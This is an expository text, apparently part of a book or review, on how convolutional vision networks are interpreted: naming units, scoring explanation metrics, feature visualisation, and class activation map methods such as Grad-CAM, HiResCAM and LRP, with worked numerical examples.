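A single word can't describe a channel that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers. Compositional Explanations (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to such cases by searching for the combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that has the highest intersection over union (IoU) with the unit. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of the 120 clock images, 100 of the 150 cauliflower images, and no others. Counting whole images, "clock" has an IoU of 100/220 = 0.45 and "cauliflower" 100/250 = 0.40, while "clock OR cauliflower" has 200/270 = 0.74.

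The search keeps a longer formula only if it raises the IoU, so allowing longer formulas cannot worsen the fit on the images used for the search. The improvement is convincing only if it also holds on new images.

In a formula such as "dog AND NOT snout", NOT means only that the unit's active regions tend not to overlap with snouts. It doesn't show that snouts suppress the unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *What is Missing?*, under which a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This can happen when something else in the image activates the unit and a channel that detects the concept feeds into the unit with a negative weight.

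To look for such units, they took the 100 images that most activate each channel in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a patch of 48×48 pixels into a random corner. The average activations were as follows:

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| One with the lowest activation | 0.94 | 0.03 |

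The patches in the last row were selected for their low activations, so some drop is unsurprising. But the drop is large, and it occurs in images that otherwise activate the channel strongly. Patches showing a concept that a formula had excluded with NOT caused no such drop. In VGG-19 they lowered the activation to 2.51, about the same as random patches in the same channels (2.53).

Channels that were important for one class often encoded the absence of a similar class. For example, a channel that responded to Border Collies was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Descriptions based on the images that most activate a channel miss this suppression, because those images rarely contain the suppressing concept.

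### Scoring the names

Researchers have judged names in many ways, which makes the naming methods hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most of these evaluations have the same form. One list of numbers gives the unit's activation on each input, a second gives the presence of the named concept, and a metric compares the two. Their framework, NeuronEval, covers evaluations from 19 studies and compares 18 metrics. The evaluations also differ in which images they use, where the concept labels come from, and whether those labels apply to whole images or to pixels.

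The choice of metric alone can reverse a result. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 1,000 images, all of them among the 100 images of dogs. The label "dog" agrees with the unit on those 10 images and on the 900 images without dogs, so its accuracy is 91%. An unrelated label, "teapot", applies to 5 other images. It disagrees with the unit on only 15 images, so its accuracy is 98.5%. "Teapot" scores higher because accuracy counts every image that has no teapot and doesn't activate the unit as a success. IoU leaves those images out, giving "dog" 10/100 = 0.1 and "teapot" 0/15 = 0.

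Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests that any reasonable metric should pass. Both make a unit's correct labels worse, which should lower the score. The Missing Labels Test removes half the labels at random, as if the name were too specific. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random images until there are twice as many, as if the name were too general.

Suppose the unit in the example is a perfect beagle detector that outputs 1 for the 10 beagles and 0 for everything else. Five common metrics and two better ones then give these scores:

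| Metric | Correct labels (10 images) | Half missing (5 images) | Doubled (20 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating images that have the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC: chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
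| MAD: average activation with the concept minus average without | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Recall can't tell "beagle" from a name that is too broad, and precision can't tell it from one that is too narrow. Accuracy barely changes in either test. AUC and MAD barely change when half the labels disappear, and the change becomes even smaller for rarer concepts. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "inverse AUC". The version with the roles of unit and concept swapped fails the Extra Labels Test instead.)

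They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated ideal units. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The failures come mostly from rare concepts. For simulated units active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels Test. But sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rarely active features, so the failing metrics are least reliable for the units researchers increasingly want to name.

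When people look at a unit's top images and judge whether a name fits, they are also, in effect, measuring recall. People checked the labels from Network Dissection this way. They would have had no reason to reject "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, since every top image shows an animal.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't show which metric works best. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each metric ranks correct names above incorrect ones for units with known concepts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88. IoU scored 0.81, and precision scored 0.80 even though it fails the Missing Labels Test.

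How good LINE looks depends on the metric. Averaged over six networks, its names have an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails one of the tests, and that both LINE and the benchmark rely on generated images, which could favour their method. They therefore also used a model similar to CLIP to score how well each image matches a unit's name, and measured the correlation between those scores and the unit's activations. LINE again came first overall, but with a correlation of only 0.047, against 0.041 for the next best method. Errors in the matching model lower these correlations. Even so, a name with a nearly perfect AUC may explain less than 1% of the variation in a unit's activation across ordinary images.

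### How many images a name needs

The score of a name also depends on which images happen to be in the sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat naming as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that fits human labels, and naming searches for a label that fits part of a network, so standard results from learning theory apply. With n random images and m possible names, the measured accuracy of every name is within

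√(log(2m/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ. For AUC, one replaces n with ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of images that contain the concept.

With 50,000 images, 1,000 names and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.01 for accuracy. For AUC it is 0.03 if the concept appears in 10% of the images, but 0.33 if it appears in 0.1%. The name with the highest measured score can fall short of the best name by up to twice the margin, so for rare concepts the guarantee is practically worthless. Accuracy's smaller margin is no reason to prefer it, because accuracy wrongly ranks "teapot" above "dog", and a large sample would only make that ranking more certain.

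To measure how stable the names are, Yan and colleagues resampled their images 100 times and named units of a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection gave more stable and concrete names than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because it uses the location of the activations. CLIP-Dissect's names included abstract words such as "fostering". The researchers recommend reporting a set of names that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and they derive a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right name. The proof assumes that the right name is among the candidates and scores clearly higher than the others. Resampling one collection of images also can't show how the names would change with a different collection, and changing the collection made a large difference for CLIP-Dissect.

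### Pictures instead of names

Instead of naming a unit, one can show the images that activate it most, often the top nine. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that such images can be ambiguous. If they show birds on branches, the unit may respond to the birds or to the branches. The top nine may also show only one of several things that activate the unit. For example, one unit in a version of AlexNet responded to both human and lion faces.

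Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, creates an image for the unit instead. It starts with random pixels x and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the unit's activation a(x):

x ← x + ε ∂a(x)/∂x,

where ε is the size of the step. This is gradient ascent. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

On its own, this procedure usually produces an image that activates the unit strongly but looks like noise to people. Researchers therefore maximise a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, such as those with large differences between neighbouring pixels. They may also blur, shift or rotate the image between steps. Nguyen and colleagues describe a stronger constraint, which is to search only images that a separate generator network can produce. The results look much more realistic, but part of what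 people recognise in them may come from the generator rather than the unit.

The pictures can be hard to interpret even when they are recognisable. Images made for the "bell pepper" output often contain pieces of pepper scattered across the picture. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin and not the shape, or it may be easier for gradient ascent to add pieces than to assemble one whole pepper. A picture is also not necessarily specific to its unit. An image that maximises the output for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike.

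### Whether the pictures are reliable

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to a network can change a unit's picture almost at will without noticeably changing how the network behaves on ordinary images. Few users need to worry about such tampering, so the researchers also examined an unmodified Inception-V1.

They made a picture for each output unit and compared the network's processing of it with its processing of photographs of the same class. If the picture for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. They calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of activations in every layer, then rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

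Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the result was close to 0, meaning that photographs of cats were about as similar to the picture made for "cat" as to photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

This conclusion may be too broad. The correlation covers all the units in a layer, including many that respond to backgrounds and lighting, and a picture could miss those but still contain the parts that matter for "cat". Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its simplest features. They expect more similarity in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects, but the pictures mostly failed there too. The test also used only output units, so it doesn't directly show how reliable the pictures are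 for hidden ones.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a critique of research on explainable AI, Freiesleben and König (2023) object to feature visualisation because synthesised images are unlike anything in the training data, and models that agree on ordinary data often disagree on such inputs. A unit's response to these images shows how the model behaves on them, but it may have little to do with what the unit does in normal use.

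Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of the method could guarantee reliable pictures. Suppose a user sees the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, along with both values, and has to predict the unit's activation for a new image. If the user guesses the midpoint of the two values, the error is at most half the range. The researchers proved that no way of using the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even trained ones. They also proved that none can guarantee that the user will know whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

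A unit that sees only two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Consider two possible units:

a(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and b(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Two units can respond differently to most images even if the same images maximize and minimize both. For example, let x and y be the brightness of two pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let unit a output 0.9x + 0.1y and unit b output 0.1x + 0.9y. Both units have their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when they are black, so pictures of these extremes are identical for a and b. But if only the first pixel is white, a outputs 0.9 and b outputs 0.1. The pictures show that both weights are positive but not how large they are. The extreme inputs and their outputs are guaranteed to determine a unit's function only under much stronger assumptions, for example that the unit is a linear function of a single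 number.

The proof concerns the worst case, so pictures may still usually be informative for the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with real images.

### What people learn from the pictures

Experiments with people show that synthesised pictures contain useful information, but photographs are more useful. In a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw either synthesised pictures or strongly activating photographs for a channel of Inception-V1, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised pictures and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs are also much easier to produce. But the participants had to distinguish a strong activation from a weak one, which is easier than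 predicting how a channel responds to ordinary images.

Newer networks are more accurate, but their units are not easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran similar experiments on a range of networks and found no benefit from larger models, larger training datasets, newer architectures or different training methods. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The study assumes that single units represent features, as the researchers acknowledge. A newer network might have equally clear features in directions that combine many channels, and these experiments would not find them.

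### Whether networks learn human concepts

All these methods would work best if networks developed human concepts on their own. The main evidence that they do is that Network Dissection found object detectors in networks trained only to recognise scenes. The rotation test suggests that these detectors were not an accident of the matching procedure. Oikarinen and Weng also found that in the final layer of ResNet-50, a unit's name tends to be closer to a class's name when the weight between the unit and the class is larger. The correlation is weak, at 0.12 over all two million weights and 0.26 for the largest 50,000. Some resemblance is expected so close to the output, because the network was trained to predict the classes, which are human categories.

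Freiesleben and König consider it a misconception that networks accidentally learn human concepts, for several reasons:

- Some training methods work against it. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them.
- A unit that is active when wings are present may have little effect on whether the network recognises a bird.
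- People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and deal with many different tasks. A classifier has one task and can often solve it with shortcuts.
- Tiny changes to an image can change a network's prediction, which suggests that it uses features people don't notice.

The first two reasons count against single units more than against human concepts in general. A network could represent wings as a direction in activation space, or in several redundant channels, and still use that concept. The other two reasons are more fundamental because they suggest that a network may not need concepts like ours. But they don't show that it never learns any, and training on human labels does push it towards human categories.

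The disagreement also depends on what counts as a concept. Lee and colleagues found that some researchers define concepts as features that people can interpret and that matter to the model's decision, in which case a network can't have a concept that people don't understand. Others mean any notion that words can describe. By either definition, a network could learn a human concept but relate it to other concepts in an unfamiliar way. Lee and colleagues show an example in which the class vectors of a small ResNet were grouped by similarity. The dugong, a marine mammal, was placed near snorkels and other things found in the sea, whereas WordNet, a database of English words, classes it with elephants and gazelles. The network's grouping seems to reflect typical backgrounds.

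Finding a name for every unit can't settle the dispute, because naming methods return human words whatever the unit does. The LINE results show that a fixed vocabulary can miss better names, but those names are still human words. Names that predict a unit's activations across all kinds of images would be stronger evidence, but the low correlations for LINE suggest that current names rarely predict them.

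If some units match no existing concept, people might learn new concepts from the network. FaCT, for example, has concepts that match no available annotation. In 2023, Schut and colleagues tried to teach people new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program built on a convolutional network. They extracted directions that represent strategies absent from human games, then showed four grandmasters positions illustrating these strategies, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four solved more new positions of the same kind than before.

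Four players are a very small sample. Chess also has an advantage over image classification, because the program's preferred move provides a clear test of whether someone has learned the concept. For an image classifier, one could show people examples of an unnamed feature and ask them to predict its activation on new images. To avoid the weakness of recall, the test would have to include images that resemble the examples but don't activate the feature.

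## Projecting a layer back onto the image

A user who knows that a channel responds to wheels still has to find out which part of a particular photograph led the network to predict "car". Because a convolutional layer's activations form a grid, the user can combine them into a heatmap, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and lay it on top. Most such methods produce a class activation map, a weighted sum of the layer's channels, and differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

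### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Let A_c(p) be the activation of channel c at position p, and let N be the number of positions in the grid. The original method, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, works for networks that average each channel over the grid and then add up the averages with weights w_c:

score = Σ_c w_c · (1/N) Σ_p A_c(p) + b.

The order of the sums doesn't matter, so this equals

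score = (1/N) Σ_p [Σ_c w_c A_c(p)] + b.

The expression in square brackets is the heatmap's value at each position. These values average to the class score minus the constant b, so the heatmap shows exactly how much each position contributed in this last step. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet have this design, but VGG-16 passes its last grid through three fully connected layers, in which every activation has its own weights.

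Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other networks by taking the weights from gradients. If G_c(p) is the rate at which the class score changes with A_c(p), then

α_c = (1/N) Σ_p G_c(p),

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU(Σ_c α_c A_c(p)).

The ReLU removes negative values, which probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the object in question. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. In VGG-16, their map has 14×14 cells, and they enlarge it by interpolation.

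Grad-CAM needs no retraining, only one forward pass and one partial backward pass. It gives the same map as the original method, CAM, on networks that CAM can handle. Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to locate objects in ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the strongest region of the map. With VGG-16, the box or the label was wrong for 56.5% of images. CAM had a similar error rate, 57.2%, but it required redesigning the network, which raised the network's classification error by three percentage points.

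### What the averaging hides

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that it can therefore highlight places that the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(p) = Σ_c G_c(p) A_c(p).

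Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, and both activations are 2. The gradient of the class score is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so the score depends only on the first position.

| Method | Weights | Map |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 1 and 0 | (2, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 and 0.5 | (1, 1) |

Grad-CAM gives both positions the same score, although the second has no effect on the network's output. If the second activation were 4 instead of 2, HiResCAM would still give (2, 0), but Grad-CAM would give (1, 2) and highlight the second position more strongly than the first.

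HiResCAM comes with a guarantee if the network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolution and the user applies the method to that convolution. The class score is then

score = Σ_c Σ_p w_c(p) A_c(p) + b,

and the gradient of each activation is simply its weight w_c(p). The values in the map are therefore the terms of the sum, grouped by position, and they add up to the class score minus b. If the network also averages each channel first, as ResNet-50 does, the gradient of a channel is the same everywhere and averaging it changes nothing. In that case the original method, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map. Draelos and Carin's objection therefore doesn't apply to the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, but it does apply to earlier layers and to networks such as VGG-16.

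With several fully connected layers, HiResCAM has no guarantee either. Suppose the class score is ReLU(a₁ − a₂), with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. The score and both gradients are zero, so the map is blank, even though removing the second activation would raise the score to 2. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only positions in the grid, and each of these depends on a much larger part of the image than the patch beneath it.

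Grad-CAM's maps often look better than HiResCAM's, even though they are less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed raters pairs of maps for 250 image-class combinations, from a ResNet-34 altered so that the two methods would differ. For most classes, the raters more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called it bigger in 71% of comparisons and smaller in 14%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with outlines of the objects, with an average intersection over union of 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

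Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use such overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. In their chest scan examples, HiResCAM showed that a network had based two lung findings on the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who trusted Grad-CAM might have rejected a network that was using the right part of the scan.

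Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe the averaging problem with matrices. They put the gradients in a matrix G, with one row per position and one column per channel. A map that uses a matrix W in place of G predicts the effect of a small change in the activations with an error of at most

‖G − W‖ × ‖change‖.

In Grad-CAM, all the rows of W are the same. In the example above, G is (1, 0), W is (0.5, 0.5), and the distance between them is 0.71. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replace W with the closest matrix to G that has a limited number of independent spatial patterns, and prove that even a matrix with one such pattern never does worse than Grad-CAM.

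HiResCAM uses G itself, though, so its distance is zero and no approximation can improve on it by this criterion. Their method nevertheless had 71% higher accuracy than HiResCAM at placing the hottest point of the map on a tumour in brain scans. This improvement in localisation may come largely from combining several layers, and it doesn't show that the map is more faithful.

### A network that cannot use part of the image

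Researchers can rarely prove that a network ignored a region of an ordinary photograph. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) therefore trained a network that had no access to the bottom of the image. They started from VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer to leave a grid of 14×14 positions, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer.

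The five remaining rows have receptive fields that extend well below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot affect the prediction. That is 24% of the image, rather than nine fourteenths. The network still had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the mask.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 100 test images by placing a strip from one photograph of an animal below part of another photograph of the same species, so that the lower animal lay in the inaccessible band. For 100 more images, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another. They measured the share of each heatmap that fell in the band as

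share = ‖map in the band‖ / ‖whole map‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A correct map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere scores √0.24, or about 0.49.

| Method | How it weights a channel | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when only the channel's active region is visible | 0.20 | 0.19 |
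| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score when the channel is set to zero | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the activations, regardless of class | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at every position | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM scores 0.23, when the correct value is zero. Its score is less than half that of an even map and corresponds to only about 5% of the map's squared intensity, but the map still highlights an animal that could not have influenced the prediction. A user would have no reason to doubt the map, since the animal belongs to the predicted class.

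Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do little better, even though they measure a channel's effect by changing the image or the channel instead of using gradients. More accurate weights therefore don't solve the problem as long as each channel has a single weight. EigenCAM doesn't use the layers after the grid, so it can't detect the mask.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the error occurs in a simple network with random weights, one convolution and one fully connected layer. If the network has more than 20 filters and no access to the lower half of the grid, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black. With random weights, the sum over channels is about as likely to be positive as negative, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so the experiment with VGG-16 matters.

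HiResCAM has a perfect score, but its heatmap contains a different error. Its values are zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, and enlarging the map turns these into 136 blank rows of pixels, or 61% of the image. The network has access to 82 of those rows through the receptive fields of the cells above. Enlargement treats each cell as though it depended only on the pixels beneath it, so the heatmap can be wrong even if every value in the grid is right. Some of the 82 rows may have little influence, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually count for less, but a blank region on the heatmap does not prove that the network ignored it.

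### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains the last convolutional layer, while many other attribution methods explain the input pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that this difference makes comparisons unfair. To compare methods at the same layer, they split the network in two, treated the first part as preprocessing, and applied every method to the second. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

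Their first test uses images made of four photographs in a 2×2 grid, each of a different class that the network recognises with at least 99% confidence. For one of the classes, the localisation score is

positive attribution inside the right photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid.

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test can penalize faithful maps because all four photographs affect every class score. If two of them show different breeds of dog, the network may use the second dog as evidence for the first dog's breed, and a map that correctly showed this would lose points.

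The second test removes this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutions separately and giving it its own final layers, so the other three cannot influence its class score. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that merely highlights features of the class will mark both, although only one can have contributed to the score.

Grad-CAM marked both butterflies because it applies each channel's weight to the whole grid, and a channel that detects butterflies is active wherever there is one. If the two butterflies activate the channels equally, the localisation score cannot exceed 0.5. Methods that keep a separate gradient for each position scored nearly perfectly, because the gradients for disconnected photographs are zero.

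However, this test changes the network. An ordinary ResNet-152 averages over the whole grid, which makes Grad-CAM exact at the last layer. The disconnected version averages over only one quarter for each class score, so the gradients differ between quarters, and Grad-CAM averages them together. Its failure on the altered network therefore doesn't carry over to the last layer of the original. Rao and colleagues add that a perfect score is only a minimum requirement, since the test can't detect errors inside the right photograph.

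When applied at the same layer, several methods were much more similar than they had seemed. Two of them are input × gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, and integrated gradients, which replaces the gradient with its average as the input grows from zero to its actual value. Both gave noisy maps that hardly distinguished the four photographs when applied at the pixels, but they located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last convolutional layer.

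For ResNet-152 this follows from algebra. After the last convolution, h consists only of averaging and weighted sums, so its gradient does not depend on the activations. Averaging the gradient along the path from zero therefore leaves it unchanged, and integrated gradients equals input × gradient. The "input" at this layer is the activations, so input × gradient is HiResCAM, which equals Grad-CAM in this kind of network. In VGG-19, which has fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, the methods are similar but not identical.

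A clean map is thus easy to get from the last convolutional layer, because little of the network is left to explain. In ResNet-152, a map from this layer accounts for only the last of the 152 layers. It shows which cells of the grid raised the class score, but not how the convolutions computed the values in those cells or which pixels they used. When Rao and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to earlier layers, where h is more complicated, it located objects poorly. At the pixels, its typical score was lower than that of a uniform map.

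### Smoothing a map of the whole network

Maps computed at the pixels cover the whole network but are often too noisy to read. Rao and colleagues blurred them with a filter 129 pixels wide, on images 448 pixels wide. On VGG-19, integrated gradients at the pixels then located photographs about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, and did better with a wider filter.

The two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same images. On VGG-19, blurring raised the rank correlation between their localisation scores from 0.30 to 0.78. This is some evidence that, for VGG-19, a final-layer map often highlights roughly the same region as a map of the whole network. But two heatmaps can get the same score by highlighting different parts of a dog, so correlated scores don't show that the heatmaps themselves match. On ResNet-152, blurring raised the correlation only from 0.16 to 0.48, so the evidence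 is weaker for the kind of network in which Grad-CAM is exact at the last layer.

Rao and colleagues suggest why blurring helps. In a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs and max pooling, the values of input × gradient add up to the class score, apart from constants. Single pixels have erratic positive and negative values, but their sum over a small area can summarise well what that area contributed. But blurring did little for input × gradient on ResNet-152, where the correlation with Grad-CAM never exceeded 0.18. They suspected batch normalisation, which centres the activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. A version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation had the same problem, which supports this.

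### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels, instead of jumping to them from the last grid. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. There are several rules for handling negative contributions, and the result depends on which one is used.

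Suppose a unit's three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −3, giving an output of 3, and its relevance is also 3. One common rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance among the inputs.

| γ | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 1.67 | −2 |
| Very large | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last row uses the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions. All three rows add up to 3, and nothing in the network determines which is right.

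In Rao and colleagues' tests with four photographs, LRP with the z⁺ rule in the convolutions located the right one better than any other method and did well at every depth, including at the pixels. LRP did poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, especially at the pixels. Rao and colleagues think the z⁺ rule succeeds because it never changes the sign of relevance as it passes it back. The map at the pixels then inherits its pattern of positive and negative regions from the last layer, where most methods do well. If so, the high score at the pixels is little evidence of how well LRP explains the earlier layers, since the z⁺ rule leaves out whatever those layers subtracted.

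They also constructed a case in which the z⁺ rule fails. They added two units to the disconnected network, each collecting the activations of all the photographs that cannot affect the class score. One unit adds the total to the score and the other subtracts it, so the network's predictions stay the same, but the z⁺ rule follows only the unit that adds. If the real evidence contributes 3 and the added units contribute 100 and −100, the score is still 3, but 97% of the relevance goes to photographs that have no effect. Gradients are unaffected because the two routes cancel in the gradient as well. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but partial cancellation is common in networks with negative weights, and the example shows that an LRP map that looks faithful depends on how the network arranges its calculations.

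### Sharper maps from earlier layers

A cell in a 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide, so a map from that grid cannot show the outline of a small tumour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue from this geometry that adding earlier, finer layers should help when the target occupies fewer than about four cells. In their experiments, combining layers raised the share of images in which the map's highest value fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only 1 point for the largest.

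Applying Grad-CAM directly to an earlier layer doesn't work well. A channel there may detect edges all over the picture, and a single weight for the whole channel can't separate the edges of a cat from those of a sofa. Three methods avoid this problem.

LayerCAM gives every position its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero first:

LayerCAM(p) = ReLU(Σ_c ReLU(G_c(p)) A_c(p)).

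LayerCAM can produce a detailed map from a single early layer. However, gradients and the resulting maps become noisier with distance from the output. LayerCAM also drops negative gradients, which hides evidence against the class. For example, if two channels at one position both have an activation of 1, with gradients of 3 and −3, their effects cancel and HiResCAM gives 0, but LayerCAM gives 3.

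Poly-CAM, which Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, developed, uses no gradients. It starts with a map from the last layer, enlarges it to the size of an earlier grid, and multiplies it by a map from that grid. Before multiplying, it divides each value in the earlier map by the average of its block. Suppose one cell of the late map has a value of 6, and the four cells beneath it in the earlier map have values of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, so they become 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the result is 24, 0, 0 and 0. The average over the block is still 6, but all of it has moved to one corner. (In practice the averages shift slightly because the method interpolates between cells.)

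Repeating this from layer to layer gives a map as fine as the image. In Englebert and colleagues' examples, it highlights the spots of a salamander and the pipes of an organ. It also suggested that a network trained to find fractures in X-rays was relying on the plaster cast. But the multiplication assumes that a late cell got its value from the earlier cells directly beneath it. A strong early activation produces a high value in the map even if the late cell depended on something elsewhere in its receptive field.

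*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) presents FG-CAM, which computes each channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM or Score-CAM map at the last layer, then passes these contributions back through the convolutions with the z⁺ rule. The detail therefore comes from the network's weights and not just from alignment between grids.

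Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16 by keeping the half of each image that a map ranked highest, blurring the rest, and measuring the average fall in the probability of the class:

| Method | 14×14 grid | 28×28 grid | 56×56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 72.9% | 83.8% |
| Score-CAM | 32.6% | 51.2% | 57.1% |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| FG-CAM, starting from Grad-CAM | 18.7% | 19.6% | 19.7% |

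Grad-CAM becomes almost useless, LayerCAM gets slightly worse, and FG-CAM barely changes. FG-CAM is probably steady for the same reason as LRP, since every finer map redistributes the one from the last layer. It also ignores negative contributions, because it uses the z⁺ rule. The test hardly measures fine detail, because it keeps half the image and a blurry map of the right region could also do well. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues leave out this measure because Zhang and colleagues had found a flaw in it.

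Englebert and colleagues used two other measures. Insertion starts with a blurred image, restores pixels in order of their importance in the map, and records how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion blurs pixels in the same order and records how quickly the probability falls. On VGG-16, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.40 for Grad-CAM, 0.44 for LayerCAM and 0.46 for the best version of Poly-CAM. On ResNet-50, the figures were 0.35, 0.35 and 0.39. These gains are modest, although the maps are much sharper.

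As Englebert and colleagues acknowledge, partly blurred images are unlike anything in the training data, so the measures may give high scores to the wrong maps. They recommend visual inspection instead, calling it the "golden standard". Visual inspection can show whether a map is sharp and lies on the object, but not whether it is faithful. For most classes, Draelos and Carin's raters more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object, although it was the less faithful of the two maps.

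### Why Grad-CAM passes the sanity checks

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, and many users take this as a recommendation. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, either from the output down or one layer at a time with the others left intact. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about the real classes, so its maps should differ from those of a normal network. Grad-CAM's maps changed in all these tests. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from Guided Backprop to add detail, hardly changed when the weights were random.

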